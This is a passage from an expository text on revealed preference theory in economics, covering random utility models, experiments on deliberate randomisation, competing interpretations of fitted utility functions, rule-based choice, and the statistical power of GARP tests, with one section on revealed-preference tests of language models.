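The inconsistencies have to cancel out, so if 51% choose chicken and 49% choose steak on both menus, at least 2% of the diners must be consistent. But inconsistency is easier to hide when there are more options. Caliari and Petri prove that with five options, changing each frequency in a random utility model by at most 0.04 is enough to give data that a wholly inconsistent population could produce.

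False acceptance can mislead a researcher about what people want. In population A, 40% of people buy more lentils than rice at both sets of prices, while in population B nobody does. A researcher who assumes that everyone is consistent will infer population A even if the real population is B, and may then greatly overestimate how many people would miss lentils if the shop stopped selling them. The researcher can avoid this by following the same people over time, as the Spanish survey did, and checking each person's choices.

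### Choosing at random on purpose

A single person's choices can also vary because they make errors while their tastes stay the same, or because they decide to vary their choices. Someone with stable tastes might want to hedge, preferring a 50% chance of each of two options to either one for certain. Their choices would then differ from one occasion to the next.

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people the same questions several times. Some repetitions were far apart, as in earlier experiments. Others came in a row, and the researchers told participants that the question would be repeated. In *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) report that 71% of participants gave different answers even when the repetitions came in a row. These participants also tended to vary their answers when the repetitions were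 far apart. Almost all the variation came on hard questions, where neither option was clearly better.

These results count against changes of mood or appetite as the main cause, because neither is likely to change between two identical questions asked in a row. Careless slips are also an unlikely explanation, since people would make them on easy questions too. But a random utility model allows tastes to fluctuate at any speed. On hard questions, where two options are almost equally good, a tiny fluctuation can reverse the choice, so the model also predicts that choices will vary mainly on those questions.

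More direct evidence comes from experiments that let people choose a mixture of options. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva gave participants lists of questions in which one option stayed fixed and the other varied, and allowed them to randomise on any question. Most participants randomised in most questions, over a wide range of values for the varying option. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) reanalyses an experiment by Feldman and Rehbeck in which 56 of 144 participants chose a mixture in more than half of the 79 menus they saw.

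Someone who chooses a mixture may not have a stable preference for it, because that choice may itself vary at random. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed an experiment to separate the possible reasons for choosing one. Random variation in choice accounted for most of the mixing, while a real liking for mixtures and an inability to compare the options each explained only a small part. If that finding holds more widely, some people do randomise on purpose, but fewer than the number who choose mixtures.

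## Three views of what a fitted utility function explains

Suppose an economist fits a utility function to someone's receipts, and a colleague asks why the person bought 5 kilos of rice and 2.5 of lentils. It would be circular to answer that this bundle had the highest utility, because the economist gave it a high number only because the person bought it. Samuelson made the same complaint about the older utility theory.

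Behaviourists accept that a utility function only describes choices, and hold that economics needs nothing more. Mentalists hold that it represents a state of mind, which exists apart from the choices and helps to cause them. Others hold that people choose as if they were maximising the function, and that we should judge it by how useful it is.

### Description, prediction, counterfactuals and causes

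The word "explain" covers several tasks, and a utility function can succeed at one and fail at another. For example, the shopper bought (5, 2.5) at prices (1, 2) and (2.5, 5) at prices (2, 1), spending 10 each time. The utility function that multiplies rice by lentils fits both purchases.

| Task | Question about the shopper |
|---|---|
| Describing | What single ranking fits both purchases? |
| Predicting new choices | What will they buy on another visit, at different prices? |
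| Supporting counterfactuals | What would they have bought on the first visit if a neighbour had already given them 5 kilos of rice? |
| Identifying causes | What led them to buy those amounts? |

The function is certain to describe the purchases because the economist built it to do so, but predicting new purchases is harder. Suppose both foods now cost 1 and the shopper has 8 to spend. Each of the earlier bundles would cost 7.5, so whatever the shopper buys will be strictly revealed preferred to both. Buying 6 kilos of rice and 2 of lentils would be a violation, because the shopper could have afforded that bundle on the first visit and chose (5, 2.5) instead. The same is true of any larger amount of rice, and buying 2 kilos or less would conflict with the second visit. Every well-behaved function that fits the receipts therefore implies that the shopper will buy more than 2 kilos of rice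 and less than 6.

This prediction could turn out to be false, so it does more than restate the receipts. It goes beyond them by assuming that the shopper will keep ranking bundles in the same way. A more precise prediction requires choosing one of the many functions that fit. At prices (1, 4) and a budget of 10, the function that multiplies the two foods predicts 5 kilos of rice and 1.25 of lentils. The other function fitted earlier, which takes the smaller of (rice + 2 × lentils) and (2 × rice + lentils), predicts 10 kilos of rice and no lentils.

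On both receipts, the shopper spent 5 on each food, so they may instead be following a rule of spending half their money on each, without comparing bundles. At any prices and budget, this rule selects the affordable bundle with the highest product of rice and lentil quantities, so the two explanations can't be distinguished from records of ordinary shopping trips.

The neighbour's gift could show whether a shopper wants the highest product or follows the rule. With 5 kilos of rice already at home, someone who wants the highest product would buy 2.5 kilos of rice and 3.75 of lentils on the first visit, while someone who follows the rule would still buy 5 and 2.5. A utility function can therefore predict purchases correctly on every ordinary visit but wrongly after a gift.

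### Utility as a summary of choices

Samuelson's 1938 note, in which he hoped to free consumer theory from the concept of utility, is the classic source of the behaviourist view. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended it in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They were answering researchers who thought brain scans and psychological experiments could show standard economic models to be wrong. They replied that economists who say someone maximises utility are only describing how that person chooses. The models don't describe the brain, so brain data can't refute them, although further choices can.

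The best argument for this view is that many economic questions don't depend on what goes on in the mind. To estimate how a soda tax would change sales, an economist needs to know how purchases respond to prices. The estimate can be right whether people drink soda for pleasure or from habit.

Critics often associate the view with positivism, the family of doctrines that tie science closely to what we can observe. In *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, Clarke rejects most of the positivist doctrines that have attracted economists but defends the claim that statements about preferences are shorthand for statements about choices. Clarke argues that this claim doesn't depend on the other doctrines. So a behaviourist about utility doesn't have to deny that people have minds or that psychologists can study them.

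Behaviourists can concede that the utility of a bundle doesn't explain why the person bought it, and still explain why purchases changed. If the shopper bought fewer lentils on the first visit than on the second, the reason is that lentils cost more then, and the fitted function describes how this shopper responds to prices. The price difference is most of the explanation, and the economist can observe it independently of the purchases.

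To answer counterfactual questions, though, behaviourists have to include the choices a person would make in situations that never arose, as well as past purchases. A preference then becomes a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. Calling a glass fragile implies that it would break if dropped, but leaves open what it is made of. The philosopher Francesco Guala defends a dispositional view of preferences in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019), where he argues that different underlying causes can produce the same disposition.

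This makes the view much stronger, because "it was fragile" is a real, if thin, explanation of why a glass broke. It suggests that the blow was not unusually hard and that similar blows would break it again. But it also makes it harder to tell which disposition the data support. The shopper who wants the highest product and the shopper who splits the money have different dispositions but identical receipts. A behaviourist can run the experiment with the gift and add the result to the data. Without that experiment, predicting the result requires some idea of what produces the purchases.

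### Preferences as causes

Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that revealed preference theory depends on the idea of preference it was supposed to remove. Economists had accepted the consistency axioms because they seem reasonable as claims about someone who has preferences and acts on them, rather than on the basis of tests. If choices did not reflect preferences, we would have no reason to expect someone who picked A over B on Monday to do the same on Tuesday.

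Sen also argued that choices can misrepresent preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. A prisoner might stay silent because of a code of loyalty while still caring only about the length of their own sentence. An economist who inferred the prisoner's preferences from this silence would be wrong about which outcomes the prisoner thinks are better for them. Sen pointed out that economists can also ask people what they prefer.

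The philosopher Daniel Hausman developed this into a general account in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). He describes a preference as a comparison of options that takes into account everything the person considers relevant, and he argues that preferences cause choices only in combination with beliefs. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), compare preferences to electrons, which physicists can't see but accept as real because their best theories need them. Dietrich and List distinguish mental states from the brain processes underlying them, so they don't think their view requires economists to study neurons.

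On this view, the explanation isn't circular, because the preference exists before the choice and has other effects. It may influence what people say they want, how long they hesitate, and whether they regret what they bought. Each gives some evidence about the preference besides the purchase itself.

Asking shoppers how they made a choice can sometimes reveal whether they compared bundles or followed a rule. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* compared people's descriptions of how they had made choices with how they had actually made them. Participants' accuracy varied widely but was often high. They were more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted, and more accurate than informed observers who tried to describe the same choices.

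Hausman's best-known argument against behaviourism concerns false beliefs. In Shakespeare's play, Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. She is only asleep, and he could have waited for her to wake. If a preference is just a choice between available options, Romeo preferred death to life with Juliet, which is plainly wrong. He preferred life with Juliet to anything else but didn't know he could have it. We can infer his preferences from his choice only if we know what he believed.

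The philosopher Johanna Thoma replies to this argument in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021). She accepts that economists have to describe options as the chooser sees them. Romeo, for example, saw himself as choosing between death and life without Juliet, and he preferred death. But on Thoma's account, this concession affects only how the options are described, and a preference can still be nothing more than a pattern of choice between options described in that way. She calls the result a limited mentalism and argues that it leaves the main reasons for revealed preference theory intact.

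Thoma's reply gets Romeo's preferences right, and economists already do something similar when they assume that a participant chose well given the prices they thought they faced. But it means economists can't rely only on what an outsider can observe. Purchases and prices don't reveal what someone believed about their options, so the economist has to get this from another source.

Some behaviourists would also try to infer beliefs from choices by watching how people bet, but this requires further assumptions. Suppose one person thinks the chance of rain is 1/2 and values money equally in any weather. Another thinks the chance is 1/3 but values money twice as much when it rains. Both give equal weight to a payment if it rains and a payment if it doesn't, so they will make the same bets. To infer their beliefs, we have to ask them or assume something about how the weather affects how much they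 value money, such as that it has no effect.

Hausman makes a related point about game theory, which assigns payoffs to outcomes that the players may never have to choose between. A shopkeeper might decide against cutting prices because a rival would respond with a larger cut. The rival's preference for responding helps explain the shopkeeper's decision, but the rival never acts on it. A behaviourist can describe this preference as a disposition, but the explanation still includes the shopkeeper's belief about the rival.

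None of this shows that a particular fitted function describes a state of mind. Mentalism gives a good account of how utility could explain choices, but the shopper who splits the money has no ranking of bundles for the function to represent. To use a function in a mentalist explanation, we need evidence that the person compared the options roughly as the function implies.

### Utility as a useful fiction

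Milton Friedman argued that the realism of a model's assumptions doesn't matter. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), he observed that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player solves the equations of motion. Nobody thinks the player does this, but the assumption works because someone who didn't usually play shots that matched the solutions wouldn't be an expert. Friedman thought economists could likewise assume that people or firms maximise something, and judge the assumption by its predictions.

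Weymark (2021), in *Vaihinger's Fictionalism Meets Binmore's Knowledge-as-Commitment*, connects this kind of reasoning with the philosopher Hans Vaihinger's fictionalism, which recommends using idealisations we know to be untrue when they help us understand the world or act. A more psychological model, such as one in which shoppers follow a simple heuristic, may also fit their choices without describing how they make them. *Behavioral and heuristic models are as-if models too* makes this point in its title.

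A forecasting study illustrates how useful a false assumption can be. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) took Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts many kinds of data from past patterns, and trained it further on simulated people whose choices satisfied GARP. For each simulated person, a computer drew bundles at random and kept each one only if it caused no violation. The researchers then tested the model on real choices from the three-asset experiment they had earlier used to compare misread prices with slips, giving it each person's first 35 rounds and having it forecast later ones.

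The extra training reduced the forecasting error by 31% for the next round, and by 17 to 18% over the next 5, 10 or 15 rounds. Assuming that people maximise utility therefore helped to predict their choices, even though most of the participants violated GARP and so weren't maximising utility exactly.

It is less clear how much utility maximisation contributes. These figures compare the model with an earlier version that had no special training in how people divide a budget. The invented people always spent exactly 100, and even someone who divides 100 at random buys fewer units of an asset, on average, when its price is higher. The model could have learned both facts from people who chose inconsistently. A comparison with invented people who chose inconsistently would show how much consistency itself contributes.

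Even a large improvement in predictive accuracy would support only predictions about similar prices and choices. Friedman's approach works best when the future resembles the data. We can use equations to predict a billiard player's shots on a normal table, but if someone replaces the balls with heavier ones, the equations will give the right shot immediately, while the player may need weeks of practice. To predict the player's shots during that time, we need to know how the player really chooses them.

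Itzhak Gilboa and Larry Samuelson gave the as-if approach a different purpose in *What Were You Thinking?* (2022), which uses decision theory to test whether a set of decisions is coherent. For example, investors might ask a fund manager what beliefs could justify the values the manager gave to different assets. Or suppose a government installs road barriers at a cost of 3 million per life saved, but rejects a rail alarm that would cost 1 million per life saved. If it counts all lives equally, no value of a life justifies both decisions.

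This use of the function tests whether anyone could defend the two decisions together. A function that fits provides a possible defence, but it isn't meant to explain the decisions, which two ministers who never met may have made for unrelated reasons. This avoids the charge of circularity, because a justification can come after the decision.

A coherence test matters more to people who want their choices to be coherent. Gilboa had earlier proposed calling behaviour irrational only if people would want to change it once they were shown the inconsistency. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested a similar criterion in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They paid people to report which axioms they wanted their choices between lotteries to satisfy, then let them reconsider any choices that conflicted with those axioms. Many wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit them.

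A modified version of the experiment found less agreement. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) concludes that concerns about bias in the original design were justified. Initial support ranged from about 40% to over 80%, depending on the axiom. In about a quarter of cases, participants violated an axiom in a clearly interpretable way, and nearly 70% of those violations were intentional. But people chose as expected utility theory requires in about 60% of cases, so intentional violations were a minority overall. A fitted function is therefore a standard that many people accept, but we can't assume that everyone who breaks an axiom accepts it.

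### People who prefer to follow a rule

The shopper who splits the money is invented, but some people do seem to choose by rules. One kind of rule, the checklist, cannot be distinguished from utility maximisation in ordinary choice data. Suppose a diner checks a menu for vegetarian dishes and, if there are any, ignores all the others, then does the same for hot dishes among those left. If each dish gets 2 points for being vegetarian and 1 for being hot, the diner always picks a dish with the most points, although they never add up any points.

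In *Identifying Rule-Based Rationality*, Halevy and Mayraz (2022) looked for a way around this problem by letting people choose how they would make their decisions. The 324 participants (198 online workers in the United States and 126 people from a student subject pool in Melbourne) divided a budget between shares in two, three or six companies. Each company was equally likely to be the single winner, and only the winner's shares paid out. Company 1 always had the cheapest shares.

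Each participant faced 30 problems with different share prices. In one set of ten, they divided the budget separately for each problem. In another, they designed a single investment rule, which a computer applied to all ten. The rule could be limited to some companies, such as those whose shares cost at most twice as much as the cheapest. It could spend the same amount on each company or buy the same number of shares in each, and it could first buy a minimum number of shares in every company. For the last ten problems, participants chose which method to use.

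The rule allowed far fewer combinations than choosing case by case, so Halevy and Mayraz argue that anyone with a utility function over portfolios would almost certainly do better without it. Yet 67% of participants chose the rule (79% of the online workers and 49% of the students).

In 28% of cases, participants chose a rule that Halevy and Mayraz match with a simple utility function. Putting everything into the cheapest company suits someone who cares only about the average payoff, and spending the same amount on every company maximises the average logarithm of the payoff. By this count, the other 72% of chosen rules had no simple equivalent. That includes the 17.5% of cases in which participants chose to buy an equal number of shares in every company, a rule that Halevy and Mayraz elsewhere describe as equivalent to infinite risk aversion. If we count that as a simple utility function,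 the proportion of rules without an equivalent falls to about 54%.

A utility function can still fit a rule that has no simple equivalent. Most of the available rules satisfy GARP, so Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits, although it may have a strange shape. A few rules can violate GARP, such as Halevy and Mayraz's example of someone with a budget of 450 who buys equal numbers of shares in every company whose share price is at most twice the lowest.

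| Share prices | Shares bought | Cost of the other purchase at these prices |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 12, 14 | 25, 25, 0 | about 436 |
| 8, 9, 16 | about 13.6 of each | 425 |

Each purchase cost 450 when the other would have cost less, so the two form a violation. The person followed a sensible rule perfectly both times. Their CCEI would be 0.97, above the usual cut-offs. A high score below 1 therefore needn't mean that someone has a utility function and makes small mistakes in maximising it.

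The evidence doesn't fit well with the simplest objection, that people chose the rule to save effort. If they had, the rule should have been more popular in the harder problems. With two, three and six companies, the share of participants whose case-by-case choices satisfied GARP fell from 78% to 58% to 50%, but the share who chose the rule was 68%, 64% and 70%. Participants who chose the rule also rated both methods easier to use than other participants did, and they didn't rush through the optional survey at the end.

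People were also more likely to choose the rule if the portfolios it produced were consistent with their own case-by-case choices. Halevy and Mayraz take this as evidence that the rule captured how these participants really decide. But someone with a utility function would also be happier to use a rule that came close to maximising it, because they would lose little by doing so. The experiment is good evidence that many people like to decide by rules, but weaker evidence that they have no underlying ranking of portfolios.

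If people have no utility function, counterfactual predictions based on a fitted one are unreliable. Halevy and Mayraz imagine an investor who buys equal numbers of shares when prices are similar, but buys only the cheapest when prices are far apart. An economist who saw only the first set of choices would conclude that the investor is infinitely averse to risk, while one who saw only the second would conclude that the investor doesn't mind risk at all. The function fitted to either set of choices would match that set perfectly but fail to predict the other.

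A behaviourist could answer that choosing the rule is itself a choice, and include the method in the description of each option, so that "this portfolio, reached by my rule" and "this portfolio, chosen directly" are different options. That would preserve the utility function but make it less testable, as such moves usually do. A mentalist would say that the participants' reasons for their choices are reasons for using a rule, and don't amount to a ranking of portfolios. Both can accept that the function works as an as-if device as long as people keep using the same rule.

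### Revealed preference tests of language models

Researchers have put language models through the same tests. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Yao and colleagues had four models divide 100 points between two equally likely accounts in 25 rounds, and repeated this 100 times with each model. The average CCEI was 1.000 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, 0.980 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with averages of 0.881 to 0.980 for people in similar experiments. Andrews reports that *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) found averages above 0.997 for GPT-3.5 in four kinds of choice. The scores can depend on how researchers ask. Llama and Qwen became less consistent when they had to answer all 25 questions at once or pick from a list of answers, and Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling models to act as various kinds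 of experts substantially reduced their compliance with GARP. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investments and found that their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. But changing the order of the options, or adding a third option that was clearly worse than another, could change how strongly a model favoured one investment over another.

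A score of 1.000 means that some well-behaved utility function fits the answers, or comes arbitrarily close, but it reveals little about what produced them. A model that put 50 points in each account every time would score exactly 1 without using the exchange rates between points and payoffs, just as the shopper who splits the money satisfies GARP without comparing bundles. Buchanan and Foster also prove that the standard way language models select their next word always has the form of a random utility model. A utility representation therefore always exists for a single question, and only stability across different questions and wordings is evidence of a preference. On the behaviourist view, these models have preferences to the extent that their choices are stable in this sense. On the mentalist view, we also need evidence about what causes the choices, and researchers can intervene on a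 model more directly than on a person. Buchanan and Foster trained one model to have particular attitudes to risk, and its choices then closely matched the targets. This shows that training can install a utility function that predicts a model's choices in such a task, but not that the model had a stable one before. Andrews stresses that a model can be perfectly coherent and still pursue a terrible objective.

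## How much a passed test tells us

A utility function can fit the purchases of someone who follows a rule, or even purchases made without thought. So a passed test is good evidence of utility maximisation only if people who choose in other ways would probably have failed it. Whether they would have failed depends on the budgets as well as on the people.

### Budgets that cannot produce a violation

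Suppose a shopper has 10 to spend when rice costs 1 a kilo and lentils cost 2. On a second visit, after a pay rise, they have 30 to spend, and rice costs 2 and lentils 1. The first budget buys at most 10 kilos of rice or 5 of lentils, and the second buys at most 15 of rice or 30 of lentils, so the second budget line lies entirely outside the first. On the second visit the shopper can afford anything they might have bought on the first, but on the first visit they could not have afforded any bundle that uses up the second budget. The second purchase is therefore always revealed preferred to the first and never the reverse, so the shopper satisfies GARP even if they choose at random.

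If a shopper has 10 to spend on each visit, the two budget lines cross at 3⅓ kilos of each food. A shopper who buys more kilos of the expensive food than of the cheap one on both visits violates GARP.

Household surveys often resemble the first case, because relative prices change little from one year to the next. In *Cardinal Revealed Preference, Price-Dependent Utility, and Consistent Binary Choice*, Aguiar and Serrano (2018) attribute high pass rates in survey data to this lack of price variation.

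### What random choosers would do

In 1962 the American economist Gary Becker considered people who pick a point on their budget line at random. As a group they still obey the law of demand, buying less of a good when its price rises. If each has 10 to spend and is equally likely to pick any point on the line, they buy 5 kilos of rice on average when a kilo costs 1 and 2.5 kilos when it costs 2, because at the higher price they can't afford the bundles with the most rice.

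A crowd of these people buys (5, 2.5) on average at prices (1, 2), and (2.5, 5) at prices (2, 1). The consistent shopper made the same purchases, and the function that multiplies rice by lentils rationalises them. An economist who saw only the averages would find them perfectly consistent with utility maximisation, although nobody in the crowd compared bundles. So neither a falling demand curve nor consistent average purchases are evidence that individuals maximise utility.

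Individual random choosers can fail, though. On each visit, a third of the budget line lies inside the other visit's budget, so a random chooser has a 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 chance of violating GARP. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by simulating many random choosers with the actual prices and budgets and counting the share who violate GARP. The power is 11% for the two crossing budgets and zero for the two that never cross. In the experiment with children and snacks, 98% of simulated random choosers violated GARP at least once, so passing that test was much more informative.

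The test's power depends on how the simulated people choose. If they spend a random share of their budget on rice, always between a third and two thirds, they never choose from the part of the budget line where violations occur, so the power is zero. If they instead spend either 10% or 90% on rice, with equal chances, a quarter of them violate GARP. Crawford and De Rock point out that there are many alternatives to rational choice and no obvious benchmark among them. James Andreoni and co-authors suggest drawing the simulated choices from those that real people made, which at least rules out random choosers unlike anyone in the data.

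Andreoni and co-authors also propose the Afriat Power Index, which doesn't require random choosers. For data without violations, it measures how much the budgets would have to change to create one. Each of the consistent shopper's bundles would have cost 12.5 on the other visit, so the budgets of 10 would have to grow by just over 25%. A small figure means the shopper passed a sensitive test, because slightly different budgets would have exposed a conflict.

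### Predictive success

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991 that a theory should get credit for the outcomes people choose and lose credit for the outcomes it allows. His measure of predictive success is

predictive success = pass rate − area,

where the area is the share of all possible outcomes that would pass. With the two crossing budgets the area is 8/9, or about 0.89. If 95% of shoppers pass, the predictive success is only 0.06. If 60% pass a harder test with an area of 0.05, it is 0.55, although far more people fail. A theory that allows everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that allows nothing scores 0 − 0 = 0. A negative score means that real people pass less often than people who choose at random.

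Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied this measure to revealed preference tests on a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers. They found that GARP was not very restrictive in these data, according to *Positively-homogeneous Konus-Divisia indices and their applications to demand analysis and forecasting* (2015). A high pass rate from this panel is therefore weak evidence that the consumers maximise utility. Beatty and Crawford conclude that allowing for how restrictive the test is can radically change our view of how well economic theory performs.

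A weaker theory can have higher predictive success than utility maximisation if it accommodates many more real people and only a few more random ones. For example, Aguiar and Serrano split GARP into WARP and a new condition, acyclic enticement, which compares the savings that a shopper passed up. The inconsistent shopper who bought (2, 4) and then (4, 2) satisfies the new condition, because the saving passed up was 2 each time and so neither bundle counts as more enticing than the other. The shopper who bought rice, then lentils, then beans fails it, because each food was strictly more enticing than the next. In experimental and supermarket data, acyclic enticement alone had higher predictive success than either WARP or GARP.

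Selten's measure counts only exact passes, so a near miss reduces the pass rate as much as a complete failure does. Drew Fudenberg and co-authors use two measures that take the size of the errors into account. The first, completeness, is the share of the predictable variation in behaviour that a theory captures:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of the naive rule − lowest possible error).

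Suppose a naive rule has an average error of 10, a theory has an error of 4, and no prediction based on the same information could get below 2. The theory removes 6 of the 8 points of error that could be removed, so its completeness is 6/8 = 75%. Expected utility scored 85.1% on a measure of this kind in the three-asset experiment.

A theory can be complete just because it is flexible enough to fit anything. The second measure, restrictiveness, is meant to detect this. It is calculated by fitting the theory to invented behaviour and dividing its average error by the naive rule's. A score near 0 means the theory comes close to any behaviour, and a score near 1 means it does hardly better than the naive rule. Together, the two measures can expose a weakness that Selten's area would miss. A theory might fit almost no invented dataset exactly, and so have an area near 0, but still come so close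 to all of them that it predicts very little.

### Making randomness the null hypothesis

Bronars's power and Selten's predictive success help to judge a test, but neither shows whether a particular shopper maximises utility. Cherchye and colleagues designed a permutation test to check this. Its null hypothesis is that the person picks the proportions of goods at random, without regard to prices or budget. The test uses the person's own purchases, so the researcher doesn't have to guess how a random shopper would choose.

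1. Calculate the person's CCEI.
2. Write each purchase as a set of proportions, such as two kilos of rice for every kilo of lentils.
3. Shuffle the proportions among the budgets, scale each bundle so that it uses up its new budget, and calculate the CCEI again.
4. Repeat this for every possible order, or for a random sample of orders if there are too many.
5. Reject randomness at the 5% level if at most 5% of the orders have a CCEI as high as the real one.

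The consistent shopper bought rice and lentils in the ratio 2:1 and then 1:2. Swapping the two ratios gives (2, 4) and (4, 2), the inconsistent shopper's purchases, and the CCEI falls from 1 to 0.8. But there are only two orders, so a random shopper would score as well as the consistent one half the time. Rejecting randomness at the 5% level takes at least four purchases, which can be put in 24 orders. In an example from Cherchye and colleagues with nine purchases, the CCEI is 0.984, and 2.49% of the 362,880 orders score at least as high, so the test rejects randomness at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

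They applied the test to an experiment by Fisman, Kariv and Markovits in which people made 50 choices about how to divide money between themselves and one or two others. They also applied it to the supermarket purchases of the 494 households that Echenique, Lee and Shum had studied.

| | Number tested | Randomness rejected at 5% | Randomness rejected at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment, two people sharing | 76 | 82% | 72% |
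| Experiment, three people sharing | 65 | 92% | 83% |
| Supermarket households | 494 | 30% | 10% |

The households had an average CCEI of 0.95, which looks close to utility maximisation by the usual cut-offs. But for 70% of them, the test could not reject randomness at the 5% level.

Echenique and colleagues had started from the opposite hypothesis, that the same households maximised utility, and could not reject it for any of them. The two results are compatible because each test rejects its null hypothesis only when the evidence against it is strong enough. When the data are weak, tests that take maximisation as the null, including Aguiar and Kashaev's, will not reject it, and the permutation test will not reject randomness. For most of these households, the receipts do not provide enough evidence to decide between the two.

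Failing to reject randomness is no evidence that a shopper chooses at random. Someone who always buys two kilos of rice for every kilo of lentils satisfies GARP on every budget, and a utility function that treats the two foods as useful only in that ratio fits perfectly. But because the ratio never varies, shuffling the ratios changes nothing, and the test can never reject randomness for this shopper. Rejecting randomness, in turn, doesn't show how a shopper chooses. Someone who splits the money evenly by rule buys more of whichever food is cheaper, so their real purchases will tend to score higher than the shuffled ones.

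A stricter theory can be easier to tell apart from randomness. When Cherchye and colleagues tested for quasilinear utility, in which money is always worth the same to the shopper, the median household's score fell from 0.97 to 0.84. But the share of households for which they could reject randomness at the 1% level rose from 10% to 24%, because shuffled purchases fitted the stricter theory even less well.

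### Baskets with many goods

Shopping for hundreds of goods is harder than shopping for two, so we might expect more violations. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that nearly all possible choices satisfy GARP when there are enough goods. For a fixed number of purchases T and a growing number of goods K, the area satisfies

area ≥ 1 − C e^(−cK),

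where C depends only on T, and c is a positive number that depends on how much prices vary. The share of possible choices that would violate GARP therefore shrinks exponentially. The proof assumes that price ratios stay within fixed limits and that relative prices don't become more and more alike as goods are added.

Suppose a shop sells 100 goods. Half cost 1 on the first visit and 2 on the second, the other half do the reverse, and the shopper has the same budget both times. If the shopper splits their spending evenly between the two halves, the basket would cost 25% more on the other visit. A violation requires both baskets to cost less on the other visit, which happens only if the shopper spends more than two thirds of the budget on the more expensive half each time. With only two goods, a shopper who picks budget shares at random does this a third of the time on each visit. With 100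 goods, the random shares nearly average out, and it happens less than once in a thousand visits, so almost everyone who chooses at random passes. Averaging across goods makes random choices look rational within one basket, as averaging across people did in Becker's crowd.

This result depends on what we mean by random. If the shopper instead picks the proportions of the goods at random, as in the permutation test, the chance of a violation in this example is 1/4 whether there are two goods or 100. A shopper who keeps spending the same share on rice buys half as much when its price doubles, while one who keeps buying goods in the same proportions doesn't adjust the mix. That helps explain why the permutation test gained power with more goods in simulations by Cherchye and colleagues. With eight purchases by simulated shoppers who were close to maximising utility, the test rejected randomness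 at the 5% level for 22% of the shoppers when there were two goods and 98% when there were 16.

Crawford and Tian also ran simulations with price variation based on grocery purchases in the Denver area. With ten purchases, more than 90% of possible choices passed once there were nine goods. With 50 purchases, 95% passed once there were 20 goods. When price differences were smaller, the test stayed informative with more goods. With 25 purchases, for example, halving the spread of prices raised the number of goods at which 90% passed from 14 to 42.

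A large area doesn't guarantee that real shoppers will pass, because they don't spread their money evenly over all the goods. In the supermarket data covering 430 goods, Cherchye and colleagues found that 84% of the households violated GARP.

Researchers can make the test more demanding by assuming that goods fall into separate groups. In Crawford and Tian's simulations with 24 goods and ten purchases, 99.96% of possible choices satisfied GARP. When they divided the goods into six groups of four and required total utility to be the sum of a utility for each group, only 0.5% passed.

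In experiments, researchers can also choose the budgets. One method adjusts each new budget so that the participant can just afford their previous choice. In the simulations with ten goods, this made the test easier to pass, even though it seems like a good way to make the budget lines cross. 97% of possible choices passed, compared with 77% for budgets drawn at random. When price differences are large, scaling a budget to fit the last purchase can move it so far in or out that it crosses fewer of the others.

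### How many purchases are enough

With the number of goods fixed, observing more purchases makes a departure from utility maximisation harder to miss. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, use statistical learning theory to work out how many purchases would be enough. They assume that the person always makes the same choice at the same prices and income, that small changes in these never cause a large jump in purchases, and that the researcher draws the prices and incomes at random.

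Under these conditions, any smooth rule that fits enough purchases is probably close to the person's real one, including at prices the researcher hasn't tried. If the real rule is far from anything a utility maximiser would do, no utility maximiser can be close enough to fit the data, and GARP will probably fail. The order of magnitude of the number of purchases that guarantees this is

(1/ε²) × [ln²(1/ε) × (L/ε)^(ℓ+1) + ln(1/δ)].

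Here ε is the smallest average departure the researcher wants to detect, δ is the acceptable chance of missing it, L limits how fast purchases can change, and ℓ is the number of goods. With four goods, detecting a departure half as large takes 2⁷ = 128 times as many purchases, ignoring the logarithms. The researcher can also work backwards from a given number of purchases to the smallest departure the test would reliably detect.

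The formula gives a sufficient number of purchases, but far fewer may be enough. Gauthier and colleagues simulated people who depart slightly from utility maximisation and counted the purchases needed to detect the departure 90% of the time. With four goods, halving the departure raised the number needed for GARP by only about 37%. Detecting small departures with GARP still required large samples, while a test of expected utility detected them with modest ones.

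Gauthier and colleagues suggest that GARP may succeed empirically partly because its test misses small departures, and that expected utility may fail so often because its test detects even negligible ones. Comparing pass rates for the two theories can therefore mislead. The framework is hard to apply in practice because a researcher seldom knows L or how prices were drawn, and they describe their theorems as mainly showing what is possible. The guarantee also doesn't cover Becker's random choosers, who can buy different bundles at the same prices and income.

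### Goods the researcher doesn't see

So far, the researcher has seen everything the shopper bought. In 1988 Varian proved that if the researcher knows the price of a good but not how much of it the shopper bought, utility maximisation places no restrictions on the other purchases, because some quantities of the missing good would always make the complete data satisfy GARP.

Suppose beans cost 1 a kilo on both visits, and the inconsistent shopper bought none on the first visit and 3 kilos on the second. The purchases are now (2, 4, 0) and (4, 2, 3). On the first visit the second bundle would have cost 8 + 3 = 11, more than the 10 the shopper spent. The shopper could not have afforded it with that budget, so the violation disappears.

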